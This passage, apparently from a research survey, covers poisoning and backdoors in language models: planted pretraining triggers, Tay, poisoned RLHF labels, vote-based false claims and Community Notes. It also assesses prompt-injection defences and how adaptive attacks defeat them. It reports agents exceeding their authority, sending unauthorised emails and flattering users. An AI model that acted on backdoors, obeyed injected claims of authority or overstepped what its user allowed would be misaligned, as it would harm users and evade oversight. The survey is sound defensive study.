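A backdoor would need enough planted text in the training data to reach an assistant like Grok or Meta AI. Filters and rewriting would remove some of that text, and they removed most of the triggers and gibberish that Graf and colleagues planted. But removing text that looks suspicious may not be enough. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can learn a secret response that appears nowhere in its training text. The paper proposed this as a way for dataset owners to find out who has trained on their data.

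The model would then have to learn the association from a far larger training set than any in these experiments, and retain it through the developer's post-training. Commercial post-training is probably longer and more varied than the researchers' versions. Some developers also add a stage of selected, high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows how this stage would affect the poisoning.

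On a social platform, an attacker could get the trigger to a finished model comparatively easily, by putting it in a question to the assistant or in a post that the assistant reads for another user. The second method resembles indirect prompt injection, but the post needs only the trigger, so a filter that looks for instructions might miss it.

As with prompt injection, the damage would depend on which tools the assistant can use, and a check outside the model could still stop a harmful tool call. On a public reply account, a backdoor that makes the model output gibberish would be embarrassing, but the operator would soon notice it.

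A limited search of public sources up to early December 2026 turned up no confirmed case of an outsider planting a backdoor in a deployed assistant through pretraining data. Lakera, an AI security company, writes that poisoning "has moved from theory to practice", but it uses the word for attacks on retrieval and tools as well as on training.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that nobody has succeeded. An attacker with a working backdoor would have good reason to keep it secret, and developers could find and remove one without announcing it.

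The closest claim, which is unconfirmed, concerns Grok 4. According to an undated post on My Privacy Blog, users discovered a phrase that switched off the model's safety limits, probably because its training data was full of jailbreak prompts posted on X. If this is true, the backdoor may have been created accidentally by people who only wanted to jailbreak existing models.

Retrieval could also explain the effect, since the phrase may have led Grok to find posts containing jailbreak prompts. Repeated trials with search turned off would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

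## Poisoning a model that learns from its users

Clean post-training weakened or removed some of the behaviours that researchers had planted in pretraining. But post-training isn't always clean, because developers also use people's messages and their ratings of the model's answers. Anyone with an account can add to this data, and a coordinated group can add a lot.

### From one conversation to everyone's model

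Suppose a user asks a platform assistant when the last ferry leaves, gets the false answer that it leaves at six, and clicks thumbs-up. The service stores the question, the answer and the vote. Later the developer selects some of the stored conversations for training. The developer can use a conversation as an example, which makes the stored answer more likely, or use the vote as a reward, which makes the answer more or less likely depending on the vote. If the user typed a correction, the developer can train the model to give the corrected answer instead. The developer then releases the updated model to all users.

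A small group can have a large influence on a subject that few other people rate, much as a few planted documents can dominate a rare phrase. If a million honest ratings include only ten about ferries, ninety hostile ratings about ferries would make up 90% of the ratings on that subject but only 0.009% of the total. The model would not necessarily give the false answer 90% of the time, since it also has what it learned in pretraining.

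Meta, OpenAI and xAI all report training on user data. For xAI, this can include conversations that users rated, even if those users have opted out. It is less clear how often the companies update their models with this data. SpacexAI says it keeps refining Grok 4.5 on newer material, and *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) says only that providers periodically update their models on users' feedback.

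Feedback can also distort a model without an attacker. Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 disclosure about sycophancy, and name this tendency to flatter and agree with users as one risk of learning from feedback. People may vote for an answer because they like it, whether or not it is true.

### What Tay learned and what it repeated

The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a teenage girl that Microsoft launched on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Microsoft said Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it. Users began sending it racist and misogynistic messages, and word spread on the message boards 4chan and 8chan, according to BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*. Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets, some of which denied the Holocaust or abused women. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours and later blamed a coordinated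 attack that exploited a vulnerability.

Many accounts treat Tay as a textbook case of data poisoning. Microsoft encouraged this reading when it told the press, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". PromptRiskDB, which reproduces a case study from the attack catalogue MITRE ATLAS, describes users skewing the dataset until Tay abused innocent people unprompted. BuzzFeed News reported that Tay had absorbed the abuse as it learned.

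A simpler explanation for much of the abuse is that Tay had a function that made it repeat whatever a user typed. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) found that many of the worst tweets were copies made this way. *Repeat After Me* (2016), a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, examined tens of thousands of tweets and concluded that dictation was almost always the cause. The post also cites Russell Thomas, a doctoral student who inferred that the function was a rule left over from an older open-source chatbot.

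Repeating text on command requires no learning and changes nothing for the next user. It is closer to direct injection than to poisoning, and resembles how users later got Grok to repeat accusations from their profiles.

But some of the offensive tweets were not copies. Tay answered an ordinary question about the comedian Ricky Gervais by linking him to Hitler. The Verge also found that within 15 hours Tay had both called feminism a cancer and said that it loved feminism. Thomas, on his blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), confirmed one offensive tweet that Tay posted without being asked to repeat something.

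These tweets don't show that Tay had learned from its users, because the phrases could have come from the public data Microsoft used to build it or from earlier in the same conversation. On launch day, Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would record conversations to tailor its speech to specific people, so a user's abuse might have affected only Tay's replies to that user.

Quartz's *Microsoft's AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* said it was unclear how much Tay had learned from the abuse, and that still seems the fairest conclusion. Answering the question would require Microsoft's records of which tweets entered Tay's training data and when.

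Microsoft said it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. A week after Tay's launch, Microsoft accidentally put it back online during testing, and the bot flooded its followers' feeds by posting the same sentence several times a second (Fortune, 2016).

### Backdoors through preference labels

Experiments can test what Tay's record leaves open, because the researchers know exactly what they poisoned. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of post-training. In RLHF, people compare two answers to a prompt and mark the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. If the scores are r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer 1 is

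1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%. The developer then trains the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. A dishonest annotator can mislabel the comparisons but has no direct influence on this last stage.

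Rando and Tramèr simulated such annotators in a public dataset of about 42,500 comparisons. In the poisoned examples, the prompt contained a trigger and the label favoured the more harmful answer. They trained reward models and assistants from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Meta's open model. The table shows how often the smaller reward model scored the safe answer higher, and whether the poison produced a general backdoor in the assistant.

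| Poisoned share | Comparisons, approx. | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger | Backdoor in the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | No |
| 1% | 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% | No |
| 4% | 1,700 | 74.0% | 30.4% | No |
| 5% | 2,100 | 74.4% | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10% | 4,250 | 74.1% | 27.2% | Yes, stronger |

Poisoning only 0.5% of the reward model's training comparisons, or 212 of them, cut its accuracy with the trigger to 42.5%, so it usually preferred the harmful answer. Its accuracy without the trigger did not fall, so an ordinary test would not have detected the poisoning.

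The assistant was much harder to corrupt, and its size made no difference. Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF tolerates some hostile labels because honest annotators often disagree too. They think poisoning 5% of the labels is likely impractical for a real attacker. Poisoning 3% was enough when they ran the last stage of training twice, or when they poisoned only prompts about one harmful subject.

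Once the backdoor was planted, it also worked on subjects that the poisoned examples had not covered. A backdoor planted by training only on the poisoned example answers did not generalise in this way. RLHF therefore made the backdoor harder to plant but useful to an attacker across more subjects.

The experiment may have been easier for the attacker in some ways than a real attack. Nobody checked for hostile labels, a single annotator judged each pair, and both stages of training used the same prompts. But the attacker could not adapt the prompts to the model under attack, because the dataset already existed. A company can also vet paid annotators more easily than the millions of people who can click a feedback button in a public chatbot.

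### False claims through votes

Hillel and colleagues tested what an attacker could do as an ordinary user, who can write prompts and vote on the model's answers but cannot edit them. Such an attacker must get the model to produce a false claim before rewarding it. The team trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 were poisoned and the rest represented ordinary feedback.

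They then tested the model without the attacker's prompts, using two-choice and open-ended questions.

| Planted behaviour | Chosen from two answers | Produced in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal | 51% to 65%, up from 5% | The model kept to its original answers |
| False financial news | 80.7%, up from 34% | The model kept to its original answers |
| Insecure computer code | 53% | 60% |

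The multiple-choice results make the attack on facts look stronger than it was. A model that picks the false answer 51% of the time is close to guessing, so the poisoning stopped it from favoring the true answer without making it reliably pick the false one. When the model wrote its own answers, the false claims had no effect even in a run with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the false claims appeared in 16% of answers.

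Preference training can teach a model false facts more thoroughly when the false answers go directly into the training data. When the researchers did this with invented subjects, the model chose the false answers in 97% of multiple-choice trials and produced them in 93% of open-ended answers. An ordinary user can't add to the training data directly, which evidently makes the attack much weaker.

The insecure code was easier to plant, probably because the model could already write both safe and unsafe versions, so the votes only had to make the unsafe version more likely. This result is also more worrying in practice, since someone might run the code without noticing the flaw.

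The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the clean ratings did little to counteract the poison because they were about other things, as in the ferry example.

Rando and Tramèr instead inferred that the share of poisoned data matters more than how often the model sees poisoned prompts, because training twice with 3% poison gave a weaker backdoor than training once with 5%. But the second round of training repeated the same examples rather than adding new ones, and the comparison did not vary the amount of clean data. The attacks also differed. A backdoor for every kind of harmful request has to overcome thousands of honest labels on harmful requests, while a claim about one obscure subject may have no honest labels to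 overcome.

The training method also seems to matter. Most of the vote experiments used a method that learns from single thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes. With a method that learns from pairs of answers, the team reported rates of 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open-ended answers. These rates are far below 51% to 65%, though the team calls the effects comparable. Neither experiment shows how much poisoned feedback it would take to affect a commercial assistant, because both used small models and commercial developers may filter feedback.

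### Community Notes and the people who rate them

X's Community Notes offers a more open example of a model that learns from users' judgments. Contributors write short corrections to posts and rate one another's notes. Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to propose notes, but human ratings still determine which notes X shows. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) reports that the AI share of new notes rose from 0.2% in September 2025 to 12.7% in March 2026.

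*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June, X's own system, the Community Writer, was producing 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown as helpful. One of its models is a version of Grok that X post-trained on Community Notes data. Other parts of the system learn from past outcomes to predict which posts are likely to get a helpful note and which drafts raters would probably accept. A contributor's rating can therefore affect the notes the system writes later as well as the note being rated.

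X staff and academics had proposed this kind of training a year earlier. In the design that Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, outline, a reward model predicts how people with different views would rate a note. The developer combines these predictions into a score and trains the writer to raise it. The score follows the formula that Community Notes uses to judge real notes, which models user u's rating of note n as

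μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is how generous the user is, f_u and f_n represent the viewpoints of the user and the note, and i_n is the note's helpfulness score. If only one political camp likes a note, the viewpoint term accounts for most of its support and i_n stays low. A one-sided voting bloc therefore has less influence than it would if the system simply counted thumbs-up votes. According to Purnell, another filter blocks notes with sharply polarised ratings, even when most ratings are positive.

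This protection depends on raters being real people with independent views. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which biased raters could manipulate the system. Ratings are also scarce. A note effectively needs ten ratings to count as helpful, and Miller and colleagues found that 54% of notes still awaiting a verdict had fewer. A handful of dishonest raters could have more influence over these notes than they would among thousands of raters.

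Honest raters can mislead the model too. Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model trained for high ratings learns to write notes that are persuasive but wrong. They recommend checking that each rater is a distinct person, capping each account's influence and limiting coordinated groups. They say Community Notes systems already use such measures.

Since February 2026, contributors have also been able to suggest changes to notes that Grok drafts. De and colleagues analyzed 211,850 ratings and suggestions on 19,146 versions of notes and found that Grok is more likely to adopt suggestions that correct facts or add context than suggestions about matters of opinion. A suggestion changes the note, not the model's weights, so a hostile one would be a prompt injection. It would become poisoning only if X later trained a model on it.

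### What slower updates change

People who attacked Tay saw its reply within seconds and could immediately try something else. Someone who tries to change an assistant through votes has to wait for the next update and doesn't know which votes the developer kept. Even if the new version behaves differently, the attacker can't easily tell why. The delay also gives the developer time to look for coordinated accounts and test the new version before releasing it.

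Some systems work faster than this. X warns that a deployed model can still learn in normal use. Miller and colleagues paused updates to the Community Writer's models and software for four weeks to measure a stable system, which suggests that changes are otherwise frequent. An attacker who only wants a public reply account to post something offensive doesn't need an update, as the copied tweets showed.

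Slow updates can also make successful poisoning last longer. Tay's worst output was so conspicuous that Microsoft shut the chatbot down within a day, but a slight bias on an obscure subject could persist through several versions of a model. Standard tests may not reveal such a bias. In the experiment that put false answers directly into the training data, the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

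## Defences against prompt injection

An injected instruction can take effect as soon as the model reads it, whereas poisoned votes may take months to affect an assistant. A defence can reduce either factor in the earlier formula for expected harm, Σ p(T | S ⊕ U ⊕ C) × h(T). Training the model and screening its input reduce p, the probability that the model writes a harmful tool call T. Limiting what the surrounding software will execute reduces h, the harm that follows if the model writes the call anyway.

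### Training a model to rank its instructions

OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) proposed that when instructions conflict, a model should follow the one from the more privileged source. It compared existing models to an operating system in which any outside program can run with full access to private data. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts between three levels of authority. By 2025, OpenAI's published rules for its models listed five levels.

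Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, describe a similar defence that Meta and UC Berkeley released openly. The software puts fetched text under its own label, and training teaches the model to ignore instructions there. One example has a request for a recipe and, as its data, the name of a dish. The researchers add an unrelated question about the history of yoga to the data. The untrained model then writes a recipe, which serves as the good answer, and a reply about yoga, which serves as the bad one. If x is the whole input, p the model in training and p₀ the original model, training increases

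log [p(good | x) / p₀(good | x)] − log [p(bad | x) / p₀(bad | x)]

The comparison with p₀ discourages the model from changing more than it has to.

An earlier version, SecAlign, always put the added instruction at the end of the data. The model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which in agent tasks was often the user's own request. Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the added instructions at the beginning. The table compares both versions with the undefended model, Llama 3.3 70B. AgentDojo tests an agent on office, banking and travel tasks while it reads text that may contain injections, and WASP is a similar test of web browsing.

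| Measure | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| WASP tasks completed, no attack | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| Attack success on AgentDojo, fixed attacks | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Attack success on a text-processing test (SEP), fixed attacks | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% |
| Attack success on another text test (AlpacaFarm), attacks optimised against the model | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

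SecAlign's perfect score on AgentDojo means little because the agent completed only 6% of its tasks, so it did hardly anything an attacker could misuse. Meta-SecAlign lowered scores by at most 2.7 percentage points on the eight tests of usefulness. Its improvement on AgentDojo is specific to this Llama model, which often failed to produce a working tool call before the training and failed less often afterwards. On the newer Qwen3.6-27B, the same training reduced attack success from 26.7% to 2.2% and task completion from 89.7% to 87.6%.

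The method depends on the operator knowing which text to distrust and labelling it correctly. That is easy for a stranger's post, but harder for a document that the user wants the agent to act on. The method also does not protect against direct injection, where the hostile text is labelled as coming from the user.

### Marking and screening the text

An operator who can't retrain a model can change its input instead. Spotlighting marks text by source and tells the model which parts to follow. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the fetched material. Both are easy to add, but they rely on the same learned tendencies that an injection exploits.

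A classifier works separately from the assistant. It is usually a small model trained on examples of harmless text and known attacks, and it scores how likely each incoming text is to be an attack. The software blocks any text that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless posts.

Ying and colleagues used AgentDojo to measure how defences affect an agent's ability to complete tasks. Without an attack, their undefended agent completed 85% of its tasks. Spotlighting reduced this to 62.5%, and a Protect AI classifier reduced it to 40% because the software ended the task whenever the classifier raised an alarm. Against the most effective of their fixed indirect attacks, the classifier lowered attack success from 45.1% to 3.6%, and spotlighting lowered it to 0.3%. Sandwiching raised the completion rate without an attack to 90%, but 17.6%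 of those indirect attacks still succeeded.

False alarms are a bigger problem where attacks are rare. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight in a million pages on the open web. At that rate, fewer than one in a thousand of the classifier's alarms would be real. On Moltbook, where perhaps 2% of posts contained instructions aimed at agents, about two in three of the same classifier's alarms would be real.

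MELON, another defence, looks for an injection's effect on the agent's tool calls instead of its wording. It runs the agent a second time on the same fetched material, but replaces the user's request with a harmless request to summarise that material. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the material probably caused the call, not the user's request. This resembles the earlier test of whether a false answer comes from retrieval.

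### Limiting what a misled model can do

Ying and colleagues' own defence, AgentVisor, puts a second model, the auditor, between the agent and its tools. The auditor receives the system prompt, the user's request, a cleaned-up record of earlier steps and the proposed tool call, but not the web page or post the agent has read. It checks whether the tool suits the assistant's role, whether the call serves the user's goal, and whether details such as the recipient match what the user specified. If a check fails, the auditor returns the reason and the agent can revise the call once.

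The team reports an average attack success rate of 0.65% and only a 1.45% drop in completed tasks, but it tested only fixed attacks. The auditor is also a language model, and the software runs the agent's revised call without auditing it again.

CaMeL, developed by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, relies less on a model's judgement. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one model turns the user's request into a plan, written as a short program, before anything is fetched. A second model reads the untrusted material and extracts the values the plan needs, such as a date or an address. This second model cannot call tools or send instructions back to the first. An ordinary program called an interpreter carries out the plan.

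This separation protects the choice of actions, but an attacker could still supply a false value, such as the wrong recipient for a message. CaMeL therefore attaches to every value a record of where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the operator's rules and allows or blocks the call. These records make authority explicit, as Hardy's capabilities did.

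The protection depends on how good the operator's rules are. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of the programming language Python, which makes it hard to prove in advance where information will flow. CaMeL is also less flexible because the planner can't plan for instructions it hasn't read, so a request such as "do what the organiser's post asks" fits the design poorly.

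Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler rule for deciding what an agent may do unsupervised. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should get a person's approval or pass some other reliable check. The rule extends Willison's three conditions for data theft to cover harmful actions, such as deleting files or making payments.

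Meta gives the example of a travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's private details. It must ask the user before it books or pays for anything, and it may open only web addresses that came from trusted sources, not ones it has composed. A similar restriction on web addresses would have blocked the route Adversa used to extract conversations from Grok.

Meta's support assistant on Instagram had all three properties, since anyone could chat with it and it could reset passwords. The rule allows this if there is a reliable check, but by Meta's account the email check failed. The Bankrbot theft also showed the need for limits outside the model. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised.

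Confirmation requests also interrupt the user, and Meta acknowledges that people may approve a warning without reading it. If an agent asks about every step, the user will probably stop paying attention by the time an important one comes up. It makes more sense to ask only about actions that could have serious consequences or are hard to undo, and to show the actual recipient and content instead of the agent's description of them.

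### One post through a guarded assistant

Suppose a user tells an agent to find out when the last ferry leaves tonight and message the time to the user's sister. A stranger's public post gives a false time and includes an instruction for any assistant that reads it to send the user's private messages to another account. The agent has a classifier, the training described above, a CaMeL-like design and a confirmation step.

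The planning model receives only the user's request. It writes a plan to search for the timetable, extract a departure time, find the user's sister in their contacts and send her the time.

The search finds the post and the classifier scores it. If the classifier blocks the post, the attack fails and the agent uses other results. If the post gets through, it goes to the reading model, whose training makes it likely to ignore the instruction. If the reading model follows the instruction anyway, it still has no tools and no access to the user's messages. It can only return a value to the interpreter, which can reject anything that is not a time.

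The interpreter records that the time came from a stranger's post and the recipient from the user's contacts. The operator's rules allow strangers' text in the body of a message but not as its recipient, so the message can go only to the user's sister. The agent shows the user the message and recipient, and the user approves.

The sister is then told, falsely, that the last ferry leaves at six. Every defence worked as intended, but none checks whether a plausible statement is true. Meta says its rule does not prevent misinformation in an agent's answer.

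An AI account that replies publicly has fewer of these protections, because the reply is itself the action and nobody approves it before it appears. X can still limit what the reply contains, for example by checking links, and other services can refuse to treat it as a command.

### Why fixed tests flatter defences

Most of the success rates above come from fixed collections of attack texts. If D is such a collection, the reported rate is roughly

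the average, over all *a* in D, of p(G | S ⊕ U ⊕ C ⊕ *a*)

where G is again the set of outputs that suit the attacker. An attacker needs only one text that works, so the relevant quantity is closer to the maximum over every text the attacker could find. A defence can bring the average close to zero and leave the maximum almost unchanged, especially if its developers trained it on attacks like those in the collection.

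In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For each defence, they chose an automated method that repeatedly revised its attack based on the results. More than 500 people also took part in an online attack competition.

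| Defence | Type | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Marking or repeating text | Above 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
| Protect AI, Prompt Guard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Comparison of two runs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% against Meta-SecAlign. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the twelve defences were near zero. In a subset of cases that both people and a program attempted, the program succeeded in 69% and the people collectively succeeded in all.

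Combining several filters did not solve the problem, as the team's attacks got past the model and its detectors together. Three layers that each stopped 90% of attacks would let through one in a thousand if they were independent, but they are not independent if an attacker can look for a single text that passes all of them.

These are worst-case results. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take, and they gave their programs ample computing power. When attacking a detector, the program also received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which an outsider attacking a social platform would not normally see. But the human attackers succeeded with limited feedback, and anyone can watch how a public reply account responds. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

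The study did not test CaMeL or the Rule of Two. More persuasive text doesn't help an attacker if the software blocks the action whatever the model writes. The attacker would have to find a mistake in the rules instead, as with any other program.

Chen and colleagues accept that their model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks and write that prompt injection "is not solved".

### Scores for recent models

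Some developers now report the results of prompt injection tests in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. The table lists figures for recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
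| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, within 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | Direct injection by an automated attacker | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Indirect injection, average | 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% |

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat's account of its system card, and the other two coding rows come from Digital Applied (2026). Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection test by Gray Swan, an outside security company. The OpenAI figures are from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, which cautions that they describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments rather than the chance of a real breach.

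Opus 4.6's resistance to prompt injection depended heavily on the setting. It resisted every attack in one coding environment, but repeated attacks usually succeeded when it operated a computer through its screen. In that second setting, safeguards reduced the attack success rate across 200 attempts by only about a quarter.

The number of attempts matters just as much. At a success rate of 3.77% per attempt, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within about 18 independent attempts. Repeated attempts seem to be less effective than that, judging by the results for Opus 4.6. At 17.8% per attempt, 200 independent attempts would almost certainly have included a success, but about a fifth of the attacks on Opus 4.6 still failed after 200.

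Comparisons between system cards are unreliable. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6 but scores worse on coding, most likely because the attacks or environments differed. Each company also uses its own tests, so the table can't show whether Claude or GPT is safer.

This section does not include injection results for some newer models. Anthropic published a *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 in July and another for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, and OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3. A limited search up to early December 2026 found no comparable figures from Google, Meta or xAI for their current models. The public evidence on Meta AI and Grok, the assistants that read the most social media posts, is therefore little more than incidents and outside research.

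Chen and colleagues tested two older Google models. Fixed attacks against the newer one, Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded 2.3% of the time on AgentDojo but 74.6% of the time on SEP, the text-processing test. For GPT-5, the rates were 0.2% and 52.6%. These models apparently resist injections much better when they act as agents than when they only process text. This is safer than the reverse, but a public reply account mostly processes text, so the SEP results are probably more relevant to it.

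### Injection as a false claim about context

Training and classifiers both try to separate instructions from data. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that this approach misses many attacks. Suppose an email requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. Many legitimate emails also contain instructions, so this one is a problem only if the approval is fake.

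Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base their account on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. It holds that whether sharing information is appropriate depends on the sender, the receiver, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions under which it is shared. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend this from sharing information to taking actions. In their view, an injection gives the agent false information about one of these five factors, such as a claim that the message comes from the user or that the user has already agreed. The requested action would be appropriate if the claim were true.

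Researchers wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails to test existing defences. The emails in each pair differed only in one clause, which claimed in one version that the assistant already had authority to act and was neutral in the other. None of the emails contained the phrases that classifiers usually learn to detect.

Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's classifier, scored all 8,400 emails. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen email with a claim of authority gets a higher score than a randomly chosen neutral one. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The first version had an AUROC of 0.43, slightly worse than guessing, and the second had 0.59.

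This is a fair test of whether Prompt Guard detects false authority, but not of whether it recognises more explicit attacks, which is what Meta built it to do. Even an ideal classifier could not have made the right decision from the email alone, because the right decision depended on what the user had asked the assistant to do.

The second experiment included the user's request. In some cases the user asked only for a summary, so the assistant should not have sent anything. In others the user had authorised replies. The table shows how often each model sent an email.

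| User's request | Email | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | Neutral | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Summary only | Claims authority | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Replies authorised | Neutral | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Replies authorised | Claims authority | 97.7% | 99.8% |

Meta-SecAlign sent unauthorised emails far more often than the model it was built from. The system prompt allowed it to act when appropriate, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that its training had prepared it for more obvious injections or a simpler situation.

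But the false claim raised the rate of sending emails by only 4.2 points for Llama and 3.1 for Meta-SecAlign, and both models sent many emails without it. The experiment therefore mainly shows that Meta-SecAlign was more likely to act than Llama, not that it was more susceptible to false claims. This fits the AgentDojo results, where Llama often failed to make a tool call and Meta-SecAlign failed less often. A greater tendency to act could have improved Meta-SecAlign's score on AgentDojo and worsened it in this experiment.

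The training may also have made the model worse at reporting attacks. Neither model sent an email when tested on 4,300 ordinary injections written by people. But when told to flag suspicious content, Llama flagged 89.8% of these injections and Meta-SecAlign flagged 54.6%.

False claims were much more effective when an attacking model could revise them. Unrevised emails succeeded in 0.67% of cases against an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With up to 15 rounds of revision in each of three separate runs, the attacker succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. Without further changes, the most successful emails also worked against GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 89.3% and Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%. The attacks worked largely because the assistants could not check who had written the text they read.

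Agents also exceeded their authority when nobody was attacking them. In 300 scenarios, a user gave an agent a limited job, and someone then made a request outside those limits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these requests when it had no history of earlier work, but 7.0% when it had seen examples of legitimate requests. GPT-5.4's rate fell less, from 36.2% to 24.5%.

In another test, a colleague's email asked the model to do an authorised task and also to send an unauthorised message to an outsider. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. However, people often give instructions without stating such limits.

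### Resisting scams and resisting injections

He, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SEA*, found that a model that is good at spotting scams isn't necessarily good at resisting injections, even though an injection can be a false claim. They built simulated apps for payments, shopping, travel and other purposes, and had an attacking model pose as someone the user might trust. The attacker could act only by sending messages to the user's agent. It succeeded if the agent transferred money or revealed sensitive information without permission.

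The researchers ran each scenario once as a plain scam and once with instructions injected into the attacker's messages. The table shows attack success on the 160 Chinese tasks for some of the models.

| Model | Scam only | Scam with injection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with a safety prompt | 0.6% | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 48.8% |
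| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% |

Without a safety prompt, GPT-6 resisted plain scams better than any other model, but injected instructions more than doubled the attacker's success against it. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted scams better when the attacker added an injection, apparently because it recognised the injection and then treated the whole conversation as suspect. The safety prompt made GPT-5.4 almost immune to plain scams but still left it vulnerable to scams combined with injections.

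He and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are independent. That is too strong, because models that did badly on one test usually did badly on the other. Across all 11 models without a safety prompt, the rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order. Some correlation is inevitable, since the second test also includes the scam. But the results for GPT-6 and Opus 4.6 do show that a developer can't infer one ability from the other and needs to test both.

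Some of the resistance made the models less useful. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 refused 45% of legitimate requests, and 55% with the safety prompt. The models also rarely used the available tools to check a story. Even the model that checked most often did so for fewer than a third of the claims it could have verified. Attacks succeeded much more often when the models had no way to check.

### The impossibility argument and the reply from system design

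Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate actions. An attacker can always try to invent a context in which the harmful action would be appropriate, and an agent that rejects every such context will block a legitimate action whenever the context is real.

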